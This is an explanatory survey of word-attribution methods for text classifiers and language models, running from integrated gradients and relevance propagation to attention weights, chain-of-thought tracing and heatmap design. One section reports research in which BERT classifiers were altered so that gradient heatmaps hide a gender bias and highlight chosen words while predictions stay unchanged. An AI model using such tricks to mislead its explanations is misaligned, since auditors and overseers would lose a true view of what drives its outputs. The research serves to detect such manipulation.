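In the review example, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). The slope for "good" along the path is 2 − 3α, which averages 2 − 1.5 = +0.5. The slope for "not" is −0.5 − 3α, which averages −2.0. The scores add up to −1.5, the difference between the logits at the two ends. For any smooth function, the scores add up to the difference between its values at the two ends. For the capped network, the slope is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each copy of "good" scores +1.

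Integrated gradients improves on gradient times input just as much when the probability is saturated. If a single word raises the logit from 0 to 5, gradient times input assigns the word a score of 5 × 0.0066 = 0.033. Integrated gradients assigns it 0.993 − 0.5 = 0.493, which is the whole rise in probability.

The scores of +0.5 and −2.0 are also the Shapley values. They match because each variable appears in *F* only to the first power. For a trained network, the two methods will usually give different scores.

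Software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. Wang and colleagues use 10 and report that other numbers made little difference to their results. The placement of the points can matter more. In the review example, taking α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 gives +0.35 and −2.15, which add up to −1.8, while the midpoints 0.05, 0.15 and so on give the exact answer. Comparing the total with the difference in output is a quick check on the arithmetic, but it does not test whether the method split the total sensibly between the words. The usual reference for text is the zero embedding, which is an odd input, and so are the points in between, since half of the embedding for "good" is not the embedding of any word.

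### Models with misleading gradients

A gradient describes the output only very close to a given text, so two models can give the same output for every text and still have very different gradients. In the review example, let *f* be 1 if "film" is present and 0 if it is absent, and suppose we add 10*f*(1 − *f*) to the logit. The new term is 0 in both cases, so every review's output stays the same. But the term's slope at *f* = 1 is −10. Gradient times input now gives "film" a score of −10, making it the most important word in "The film was not good". Integrated gradients gives it 0, because the slopes along the path cancel.

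Wang and colleagues manipulated the gradients of classifiers based on BERT by merging each one with a second network, trained to have steep gradients on chosen words but almost no preference between the classes. The merged model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of the sentiment examples and 98% of the examples in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. In one version the chosen words were stop words such as "the" and "of", and in the other it was the first word of the text. The plain gradient ranked the first word highest in 8.3% of the sentiment examples before the first-word merger and in 99.5% after it. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the text with random noise in the embeddings, changed almost as much.

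Wang and colleagues used the same trick to keep a classifier's gender bias from showing in gradient heatmaps. They trained the classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, on data chosen to make it rely on gender. Pronouns such as "he" and "her" got 15% more attribution than the average token under the plain gradient. After the merger they got 56% less, although the classifier was about as accurate as before.

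Integrated gradients mostly resisted the manipulation, and it still scored the pronouns in the biographies well above average. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the method giving equal scores to models whose outputs are equal on all inputs. Plain gradients also do this, so a better explanation is probably the rule that the scores must add up to the difference in output. But when the researchers also trained the original model to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 48% of the sentiment examples, up from 2%.

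These models were deliberately altered, and the experiments do not show how often ordinary training produces anything similar. Such models matter most when the supplier has a reason to hide how the model works. LIME and Kernel SHAP are immune to this trick because they never use gradients, although other tricks work on them. Wang and colleagues advise checking a model with several methods that are as different as possible.

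### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit as an amount to be divided. It starts with the logit at the output and splits it among the neurons of the layer below, then splits each neuron's share again, until the shares reach the embeddings. Xiong and colleagues give the basic rule, in which neuron *j* receives from the neurons *k* above it

*Rⱼ* = sum over *k* of [ *xⱼwⱼₖ* / (sum over all *i* of *xᵢwᵢₖ*) ] × *Rₖ*

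Here *xⱼ* is the output of neuron *j* and *wⱼₖ* is the weight connecting it to *k*. Each neuron receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to *k*, and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Relevance passes unchanged through an activation function, which transforms each neuron's value separately. A token's score is the sum of the relevance over the entries of its embedding, so positive and negative values can cancel here too.

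The rule applies to networks, and the review model can be written as one. A hidden neuron *h* computes max(0, *g* + *n* − 1), which is 1 only if both words are present. The logit is then 2*g* − 0.5*n* − 3*h*, which matches the original table in all four cases. For "The film was not good", the output layer gives +2 to "good", −0.5 to "not" and −3 to *h*. The rule then divides the −3 between the two words. Each fed 1 into *h*, so each receives −1.5, and the final scores are +0.5 for "good" and −2.0 for "not".

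This calculation ignores the constant −1 inside *h*. If the constant counts as an input, the total input to *h* is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and each word's contribution equals that total. Each word then gets −3 from *h*, the constant gets +3, and the words' final scores are −1.0 and −3.5. Counting the constant therefore changes LRP's scores from those of integrated gradients to those of gradient times input, so a heatmap labelled "LRP" is incomplete unless it also states the rule used.

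Xiong and colleagues compared LRP with the plain gradient on a convolutional network trained on Yelp reviews. For each column of the embeddings (the same entry in every word's vector), they added up the scores of all the words in a review. They then set the columns with the highest totals to zero and had the network classify the review again. With 100 columns set to zero, accuracy on positive reviews fell to 6.7% when they used LRP scores to choose the columns, but stayed at 97.9% when they used gradient scores, about the same as for random columns. On negative reviews, removing the columns chosen with LRP made no difference, and accuracy was 97.7%. They also used the gradient without multiplying it by the input, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether LRP improves on gradient times input.

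Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to fit into this scheme because the basic rule assumes fixed weights, while an attention layer multiplies token vectors by weights it computes from the text. The product −3*gn* presents the same difficulty. Gradient times input gives the full −3 to each factor, so a rule that preserves the total has to divide it between them, for instance half to each. Early adaptations avoided part of the problem. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) carried relevance back only as far as the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, because it was ranking heads, not words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), an implementation from 2022 applied the rules inside the attention blocks but skipped the feed-forward blocks between them.

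AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, extends the rules to attention. In the efficient form that *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes, the score is once again the input times a gradient:

*R* = *x* × (modified gradient of the output)

The modifications apply at the activation functions, the attention layers and the normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector. For example, SiLU, a common activation function, outputs 0.73 for an input of 1, but its slope there is 0.93. Multiplying the input by the slope would pass back 0.93, more than the neuron produced. Replacing the slope with the ratio of output to input passes back the neuron's output, 0.73. The whole calculation takes one backward pass, so it uses about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

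### Attention weights

Attention was the most tempting source of heatmaps because it comes with a ready-made number for every token. In the classifiers that started the dispute, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a state *hₜ* for each token. The attention layer gives each state a matching score *sₜ*, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and averages the states:

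α*ₜ* = *e*^*sₜ* / (sum over all *u* of *e*^*sᵤ*)

*h* = sum over all *t* of α*ₜhₜ*

A final layer computes the logit from *h*. The weights leave out what the states contain, so they aren't shares of importance, even though they are positive and add up to 1. Suppose "film" has a weight of 0.8 and a state that the final layer maps to 0, while "good" has a weight of 0.2 and a state that it maps to +5. The heatmap shows "film" as four times as important, yet "good" contributes the entire logit of 1. Because the weights are always positive, they also can't show whether a word raises or lowers the logit. And each state already contains information from the surrounding words, so a high weight on "film" may reflect its neighbors.

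Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights behave like explanations. They first compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, the mean τ was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was around 0.1 with both. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other. With a simpler network, in which each state depends only on its own word, agreement between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This fits the idea that mixing information between words is a large part of why attention and gradients disagree.

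The second test changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and the model gave the review a score of 0.01 for "positive". Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the score at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They argue that if either word can be highlighted without changing the score, the original heatmap doesn't show that "waste" was responsible for it.

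Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the second test. The network learned its attention weights and other parameters together, so swapping in weights that no trained network produced removes the connection under study. The search also had too much freedom. The average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the output is one number, so many sets of weights will give the same result, especially when the search starts over for each review. They add that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

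They ran four experiments of their own. In the first, they forced all the attention weights to be equal. Performance hardly changed on the two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets because the model didn't need attention there. In the second, they retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary from the starting point alone. The weights were quite stable for sentences from film reviews but varied a good deal for hospital records of patients without diabetes, so the altered weights for those records are less surprising.

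The third experiment gave attention weights to a much simpler network that looks at each word on its own. The results are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
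| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Recurrent network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The last row comes from the fourth experiment, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter succeeded in training complete networks to imitate the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. On IMDb such a network scored 0.905, as good as the original, but its weights were poor guides for the simple network. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. However, the success of the imitators suggests that the weights need not show which words this particular network used. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that their results should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention.

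Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained classifiers to see how the decisions changed. The weights were a noisy predictor of how important inputs were to those decisions. Ranking the weights by their gradients often predicted their effects better than ranking them by size.

Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Attention can give a plausible account of a prediction even when that account isn't faithful to the model, although *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports a study in which attention proved unsuitable for improving human participants' understanding of a model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* points out that the positions of 2019 rest mainly on experiments, and that some later authors think the answer depends on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes attempts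 to repair attention, for instance by taking the length of each token's vector into account. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked in 2020 why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when methods made for scoring inputs already exist. If a heatmap is supposed to show what a model used, it is hard to justify choosing attention over those methods on principle. The practical case for attention is stronger than it was, because averaged attention weights do surprisingly well in recent tests on language models.

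### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents one such test. Its method, LTP, explains the logit of a given answer. The last layer of a language model stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and an answer's logit is the dot product of its vector and the network's final state. LTP passes the answer's vector back through the network, block by block, to get a target vector for each input position. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the target vector at its position.

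In the backward pass, LTP treats each block as linear by holding the values from the forward pass fixed. It separates the content that a block moves from the controls that determine how much of it moves. In an attention layer, the controls are the calculations that produce the attention weights. When content and control are multiplied, each gets half the credit by default, just as "good" and "not" each get half of the −3. For the softmax step, LTP uses an approximation from AttnLRP that is stable but does not preserve the total.

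Jantsch and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three kinds of text: factual statements to complete (Known 1000), questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), and film reviews (IMDb). They first replaced the highest-scored tokens with zero vectors, then kept only those tokens and replaced the rest. A method does well if the answer's probability falls in the first test and stays high in the second, and its total is the second result minus the first. The table leaves out two weaker baselines, attention rollout and Information Flow Routes.

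| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, mean | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| DePass, which splits up the forward pass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

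On SQuAD, where the answer depends on one short passage, mean attention nearly matches LTP. On IMDb, the scores of all the other methods drop sharply. Jantsch and colleagues attribute this to sentiment being spread over many words, and say that LTP accumulates this evidence because it follows both content and control. Their experiments with other settings give this some support. Following only control lowered the IMDb total from 38.26 to 6.54, and following only content lowered it to 27.44. However, the same model and default setting score 30.17 rather than 38.26 in the main comparison, so the exact size of LTP's lead is uncertain.

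Part of the drop comes from the texts. When many words express the same opinion, deleting a few hardly matters, so a good method is harder to distinguish from a poor one. Even random scores left the model with about 85% on both halves of the test.

The finding does not hold for every model, either. On the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, mean attention did best on IMDb, scoring 31.85 to LTP's 26.32, and it scored higher there than on SQuAD (27.87). Jantsch and colleagues also report results for Qwen, Mistral and GPT-2 models, where LTP usually leads, but none of those results include IMDb. The claim about scattered sentiment therefore rests on two models.

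LTP is faster than methods that rerun the network for each part they score. On SQuAD it took 129 seconds, against 5,371 for activation patching, which replaces one internal value at a time. The timings leave out ordinary gradients, which also need only one backward pass, and the accuracy comparison leaves out AttnLRP, the method closest to LTP in design. All the results come from a single run.

LTP's scores do not add up to the logit, so a heatmap of them shows which tokens matter more, but not what fraction of the output each one contributed. LTP also explains only one logit at a time, so a word that raises an answer's probability only by lowering the logits of competing answers can score 0.

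## Scoring the prompt behind generated text

A language model generates text one token at a time, choosing each token based on the prompt and the tokens it has already generated. Each choice is a classification over the whole vocabulary, so methods that score words for a classifier also work here. The scores form a matrix with one row for each generated token and columns for the prompt tokens followed by the generated tokens. A token can only affect tokens that come after it.

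Suppose we give a language model the sentence "The film was not good" and ask for its reasoning and a verdict. It writes "disappointed, so negative". The table shows invented scores for the main words, scaled so that each row sums to 1.

| Generated token | film | not | good | disappointed | so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| disappointed | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | – | – |
| so | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | – |
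| negative | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the same kind of matrix for models that also take images, with extra entries for the image tokens.

### Which output to explain

A single row of scores explains a single token. This is enough for a one-word verdict, but the first token of a longer answer may be only "The", and its row may reveal little about the rest. A row can also describe something other than the chosen token's logit. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores each input token's effect on one logit, on the whole distribution over next tokens, or on the model's uncertainty. In tests that removed tokens, the scores for the distribution and the uncertainty beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

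For a whole answer, the usual target is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on:

*F* = log *P*(*y*₁ | prompt) + log *P*(*y*₂ | prompt, *y*₁) + …

The log-probability of the full answer includes every filler word, so a prompt word that affects only the answer's style can get a high score.

A third target is the difference between two possible answers, which gives a contrastive explanation. Suppose "film" raises the logits of both "negative" and "positive" by 2, while "not" raises "negative" by 1 and lowers "positive" by 1. A heatmap for "negative" alone gives "film" 2 and "not" 1. For "negative" minus "positive", "film" scores 0 and "not" scores 2, which better explains why the model chose one answer over the other. With leave-one-out, Shapley values, gradient times input or integrated gradients, contrastive scores are the scores for one answer minus the scores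 for the other. They depend on which alternative the answer is compared with, so a heatmap should name it.

### Tokens or sentences

A prompt of 1,000 tokens and a response of 500 give a matrix with about 625,000 usable entries. Scoring by sentence reduces this to 990 if the prompt has 40 sentences and the response 20. The units can also be larger than sentences, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) lists retrieved documents, examples and earlier dialogue among the material to score. *TracLLM*, which traces outputs back to passages in long contexts, lists investigating attacks as one use, such as finding the text that planted a hidden instruction.

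*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) averages token scores to get a sentence score, while *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds them up. Suppose one word in a 20-word sentence scores 2 and the rest score 0, while both words of a two-word sentence score 0.5. The averages are 0.1 and 0.5, but the sums are 2 and 1, so the ranking reverses. Sums make sense when the scores divide up a measured difference in output, although a long sentence can get a high total from many small scores.

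### How generated text hides the prompt

In the invented matrix, "negative" has 0.80 of its weight on words that the model wrote, so a heatmap of the full text would colour "disappointed" most strongly. A heatmap of the prompt alone would make "film" the most important word, with half of the remaining 0.20. But the verdict depends mostly on "disappointed", and "not" has the largest score for that word.

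This happens because these methods hold the response fixed. If we delete "not" from the prompt, "disappointed" is still in the response, and the model can still predict "negative" from it. The low score for "not" is correct, but it measures what "not" adds once the model has written "disappointed". To find what in the review led to the verdict, we need a different score. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, report the same problem with long reasoning, where older tools tend to assign importance to the model's intermediate text instead of the input.

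A common method is to score each explained token against the prompt, ignore the columns for generated tokens and add up the rows. Walker and Ewetz call this row attribution. Over the whole response, it gives sensible-looking scores of 0.75 for "not", 0.35 for "good" and 0.30 for "film". However, it weights every row equally, so a remark that played no part in the verdict would count as much as "disappointed". When only the verdict is explained, there is just one row, and "film" again scores highest.

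### Carrying influence back through the reasoning

Walker and Ewetz's method, published in December 2025, is called CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations. It works in five steps:

1. Use any scoring method to score each generated token or sentence against everything before it.
2. Set negative scores to 0 and divide each row by its total, so that it adds up to 1.
3. Treat each score as the weight of an arrow from the earlier unit to the later one. The arrows form the attribution graph.
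4. Starting from the output to be explained, replace the weight on each generated unit with that unit's own row, multiplied by the weight. Work backwards until all the weight is on the prompt.
5. If the output has several units, add up their results.

In the example, "negative" has a score of 0.10 on "so". Multiplying the row for "so" by 0.10 moves 0.01 each to "film" and "not" and 0.08 to "disappointed", raising its score to 0.78. Multiplying the row for "disappointed" by 0.78 then moves 0.078 to "film", 0.468 to "not" and 0.234 to "good". The final scores are 0.53 for "not", 0.28 for "good" and 0.19 for "film".

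If *A* is the normalised matrix, with rows of zeros for the prompt words, the same calculation for every output at once is

*Y* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix. *A* contains the direct effects, *A*² the effects through one intermediate unit, and so on. The sum ends because every arrow points forward in the text.

Step 2 discards negative scores, which mark the words that opposed the output. In the review example, the Shapley values, with their signs flipped to explain "negative", are +2.0 for "not" and −0.5 for "good". Step 2 turns these into weights of 1 and 0. The leave-one-out scores are +3.5 and +1.0, which become 0.78 and 0.22. CAGE's weights therefore still depend on the scoring method, and the minus sign that would have shown that the two methods disagree about "good" is gone. Step 2 also makes the row for "so" add up to 1, even if the model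 would write "so" after almost any prompt.

Walker and Ewetz defend the step because negative weights flip signs as they multiply along a path, and unnormalised weights can grow uncontrollably. Their test on 100 questions gives mixed support for normalisation. Dropping it made the results clearly worse when the scores came from removing sentences, but marginally better when they came from attention multiplied by integrated gradients.

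CAGE works on input and output text, not on the network's internal components. Walker and Ewetz describe it as an abstraction of how influence spreads through the text, so a path from "not" through "disappointed" to "negative" does not identify any neurons or attention heads. The path also may not mean what its words suggest. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens from the English that people read in them, because the tokens serve to help produce the answer and need not describe the computation.

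### How well CAGE performed

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They used three datasets:

- **Facts:** the prompt lists nine claims from Wikipedia and the response repeats three of them.
- **Math:** the prompts are arithmetic word problems with distractor sentences inserted.
- **MorehopQA:** the questions require combining facts from a long passage.

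They tried five scoring methods on each dataset. Two used integrated gradients, and one of those two multiplied the gradients by attention. The other three altered sentences of the prompt.

The deletion test replaces prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and tracks how fast the probability of the original output falls. RISE is the area under the resulting probability curve, so lower is better. A second measure, MAS, also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the drops in probability. CAGE beat row attribution in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% on Facts and MorehopQA and 16% on Math. Some wins were negligible, such as a RISE of 0.184 against 0.185 for one method on Facts.

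The headline figure of a 40% average gain comes from a different measure, attribution coverage on Math. It counts the share of the problem's original sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. The results for two of the scoring methods show how uneven the gain was:

| Scoring method | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
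| Integrated gradients, row attribution | 0.551 | 0.160 | 0.382 | 0.582 |
| Integrated gradients, CAGE | 0.635 | 0.151 | 0.414 | 0.580 |
| Replacing sentences, row attribution | 0.237 | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.230 |
| Replacing sentences, CAGE | 0.420 | 0.437 | 0.442 | 0.425 |

CAGE raised coverage by an average of about 90% when the scores came from replacing sentences, but by only about 4% when they came from integrated gradients. On Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 8B, integrated gradients without CAGE had higher coverage than sentence replacement with CAGE, so the choice of scoring method mattered more than adding CAGE for those models.

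Coverage also assumes that a good explanation spreads its weight almost evenly over the original sentences, so a faithful explanation would score badly if the model depended on one sentence far more than the others. The distractors were easy to ignore, since each consisted of the words "Unrelated sentence."

### Newer methods for long reasoning

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) build the full matrix with a method called AttriCoT. It deletes one unit at a time from the prompt or the reasoning and records the change in the average log-probability of every later unit. Each deletion takes one pass through the model and fills a whole column, so five prompt sentences and 40 response sentences take 46 passes, including one for the original text.

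AttriCoT then fits a linear function to the changes. With single deletions and no penalty on large coefficients, the function fits exactly and its coefficients are the leave-one-out scores. The problem of repeated words therefore returns, because reasoning often restates the question. A variant also deletes random pairs of units, which can reveal such copies. However, it tries only 45 of the 990 possible pairs of 45 units, so it will usually miss any particular pair.

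Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, AttriCoT scored up to 15–30% better on a deletion-style test than an earlier method that masks sentences, and up to 70–165% better than asking a language model for the scores.

AttriCoT keeps the rest of the text fixed. Other researchers delete a step and let the model write the remainder again, which Wei and colleagues say takes significantly more computation. Regenerating the text also shows what the model would have written instead, which scores for the original wording cannot show. Without "not", for example, it might have written "pleased, so positive".

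FlashTrace, the method in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, traces importance back from the answer through the reasoning in one or more rounds. Pan and colleagues report that even one round improves faithfulness.

DeltaTrace, from October 2026, explains the log-probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, so "not" gets credit for its effect on "disappointed" as well as on "negative". The method runs the model on the original prompt and again with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. It then passes the difference back through the network, using the slope between the two runs' values at each operation. In the earlier network whose logit is capped at 2, the two copies of "good" raise both the combined input and the logit from 0 to 2. The slope is 1, so each copy scores +1, as with integrated gradients.

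Unlike CAGE's scores, DeltaTrace's add up to the measured difference and keep their signs. But the total covers everything the model wrote, so an irrelevant remark in the reasoning contributes too. To explain only the verdict, a user can make the answer tokens the target, but holding the reasoning fixed may again hide the prompt's influence.

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,243 examples with Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace had the best RISE score on 10 of 13 tasks and the best MAS score on 11. FlashTrace had a better RISE score than DeltaTrace on all three tasks that ask for the values of several keys hidden in a long text. The test replaces deleted tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses as its reference, which may favour DeltaTrace.

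Another test measured how much of the known evidence each method found when it could select 10% of the tokens. With two keys, DeltaTrace found 67% and FlashTrace 46%. With eight keys, they found 14% and 8%, while random selection would find about 10%. On HotpotQA, where each question depends on several facts, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts within 30% of the text in 87.5% of cases, compared with 85.4% for DeltaTrace.

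### Averaging over the vocabulary

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, from May 2026, needs no mask or end-of-sequence token. It compares the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when one prompt token is unknown:

score = log [ *P*(response | prompt) / *P*(response | prompt with the token unknown) ]

A language model cannot take an unknown token as input, so the method uses context-dependent replacement. It puts every vocabulary entry in that position and averages the resulting probabilities of the response, weighting each entry by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt.

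In the review example, suppose the response is "negative". Its probability is 0.82 after "The film was not good" and 0.62 if we replace "good" with a word that doesn't affect the review model's output. If the context makes "good" 60% likely and such words 40% likely, the average probability of "negative" is 0.74, and "good" scores log(0.82/0.74) = 0.10. If "good" is 95% likely, it scores only 0.01.

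Because the average includes the original prompt, a token's score can never exceed log(1/*b*), where *b* is the probability the context gives the original token. This limit is 0.51 for *b* = 0.6 and 0.05 for *b* = 0.95. The paper finds that tokens with scores near zero usually have few plausible replacements, and the limit partly explains this pattern.

A negative score means that other tokens would have made the response more likely. In one prompt, with parts labelled "Passage" and "Question", Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled answer about the launch of a space probe, and the second half of "Passage" had a negative score. Replacing "Passage" with either "Sentence" or the nonsense word "Passentence" produced a more coherent answer. The scores helped repair this prompt, but one example doesn't show how often they would help.

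The study compares the new scores with those from other methods, including gradient times input, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, LIME, and two methods that mask or replace tokens. It uses six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B. On four measures of faithfulness, the new scores were usually better than the others or close to them. But the study used only seven prompts, adapted from standard benchmarks, and each model generated one response per prompt with each of two ways of generating text. The results show that the method works in practice, but the sample is too small to rank it against the alternatives.

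### What the calculations cost

| Method | Work for one explanation | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE | The chosen scoring method for every generated unit, then a small matrix calculation | No run times |
| AttriCoT | One forward pass per unit of prompt and response | Grows linearly with the number of units |
| FlashTrace | One or more rounds of tracing | Over 130 times faster than earlier methods; 12.16 seconds for 16 examples, 21.49 GB of memory |
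| DeltaTrace | Two forward passes and one backward pass | 11.40 seconds for 16 examples, 18.76 GB of memory |
| Probabilistic attribution | One version of the prompt per vocabulary entry, for every prompt token | GPU hours on an Nvidia A100, rising with vocabulary size |

The times for FlashTrace and DeltaTrace come from Liang and colleagues, who ran both on the same examples with one round of FlashTrace. Probabilistic attribution requires 1.5 million versions of a 30-token prompt when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Trying only the most likely replacements would reduce this number, but the paper leaves that for future work.

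All five methods need at least the probabilities of the tokens in a given response, so none of them can explain a chatbot that returns only text. FlashTrace and DeltaTrace also need access to the network itself.

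## Drawing a word heatmap and how people read it

After a method scores every token, someone still has to decide how to turn the scores into colours. Depending on that choice, the same scores can produce a heatmap full of strong colours or one that looks almost blank. Even a carefully drawn heatmap can mislead, because readers also respond to things like word length.

### From scores to colours

Models often read pieces of words, so the first step is to combine the pieces' scores into one score per word. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", with scores of −1.2, +0.5 and −0.3. The sum is −1.0 and the average is −0.33. Summing is better for Shapley values and integrated gradients, because the word scores then have the same total as the token scores. Leave-one-out scores don't add up this way, so it is better to delete the whole word and run the model again.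 Gradient norms can't cancel out, so adding them inflates the scores of words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. Taking the largest norm mostly avoids this.

The next choice is whether to show the sign of each word's score. Without it, "not" and "good" in "The film was not good" would get the same colour, although their Shapley values are −2.0 and +0.5. Attention weights and gradient norms are never negative, so their heatmaps need only one colour.

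A heatmap of positive and negative scores needs two colours that meet at a neutral colour, usually white, placed exactly at zero. Plotting software often stretches the colour scale from the lowest score to the highest. In the example, this puts −2.0 at the blue end, +0.5 at the red end and 0 four-fifths of the way towards red. The word "film", which scores 0 because the model does not use it, then appears clearly red. A scale from −2.0 to +2.0 leaves "film" white and gives "good" a quarter of the full red.

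The designer also has to decide which score gets the full colour. A common choice is the largest score in the text, ignoring signs, so that the strongest word always stands out. The invented scores below show what this does to two reviews:

| Review | Word | Score | Colour strength, scaled per text | Colour strength, shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | good | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
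| The film was good | film | 0.2 | 10% | 10% |
| The film was long | long | 0.02 | 100% | 1% |
| The film was long | film | 0.01 | 50% | 0.5% |

With a separate scale for each text, "long" with a score of 0.02 looks as important as "good" with a score of 2.0. Starting from a logit of 0, the score of 2.0 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while the score of 0.02 raises it only to 0.505. Scaling per text helps readers see small differences within one text, but comparing texts requires a shared scale. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used a shared scale for SHAP scores, dividing every score by 0.405, the largest in its data.

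On a shared scale, one extreme score can make most of the heatmaps look blank. If one word in a collection scores 10, a word that scores 2.0 gets only 20% of the full colour. Clipping solves this by setting a limit, for example 2.0, and giving every larger score the full colour. The legend should then read "2.0 or more", because readers can no longer tell 2.0 from 10 by the colour.

A heatmap should at least come with the score that the full colour stands for, the output it explains and the value of that output. Printing the score next to each word prevents most of the misunderstandings above but clutters the text. On a screen, the scores can appear when the reader points at a word.

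### SHAP's text plot

SHAP's documentation page *text plot* shows film reviews scored by a small version of BERT. Red passages raise the logit for "positive" and blue passages lower it. A force plot above the text shows how the passages' contributions add to the base value, which is the output on the reference input, to give the model's output.

For one review, the base value is −2.17 and the output is 3.63. The red passages add up to +12.15 and the blue ones to −6.35, which accounts for the difference of 5.80. A logit of −2.17 is a probability of 0.10, so the model leans towards "negative" before it sees any words, which a reader could not tell from the colours alone. The highest-scoring word is "But", at 2.49, slightly ahead of "lovable" and "impressive". A person skimming the colours could easily miss it because it has so little meaning of its own.

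Another review on the page praises the comedy *Life Stinks*, yet the model gives it a strongly negative logit of −4.13. The two words of the title score −1.71 and −2.17. Their sum, −3.88, is larger in size than the whole drop of 3.41 from the base value of −0.72 to the output. If the scores are faithful, the model treated the title as a criticism of the film.

To save computation, SHAP often leaves longer passages unsplit and gives each a single score. It also merges small groups of tokens that interact strongly. Clicking on a passage shows its total score. In one review, a passage of 82 tokens scores 1.31, and the next highest score is 0.15. The passage averages 0.016 per token, but the plot doesn't show which of the 82 tokens mattered. A large coloured area can therefore mean that SHAP did not split the passage further.

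When the software draws several texts together, it uses the same colour range for all of them. For generated text, such as a translation, the reader points at an output token to see the input tokens coloured by their scores for that token. This displays the matrix of scores one row at a time. The colour scale stays the same for every row, so a row whose scores are all weak looks pale.

### How readers misjudge the colours

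*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read heatmaps correctly. Each of 50 crowdworkers saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, with darker shades of red marking the words that were supposedly more important to a sentiment model. For each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important one randomly chosen word was to the model, which produced 7,500 ratings in total.

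Schuff and colleagues assigned the scores behind the colours at random, without using a model, and differently for each participant, so long words were no redder on average than short ones. If people still rate long words higher at the same shade, the difference comes from how they read the heatmap. To separate the factors that influence ratings, the researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates a curve for each factor and allows for participants who generally give high or low ratings.

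The shade had by far the largest effect, so the participants did largely take in what the colours were meant to show. But five other factors also changed the ratings:

- **Word length:** ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the rise comes from the larger coloured area behind a longer word.
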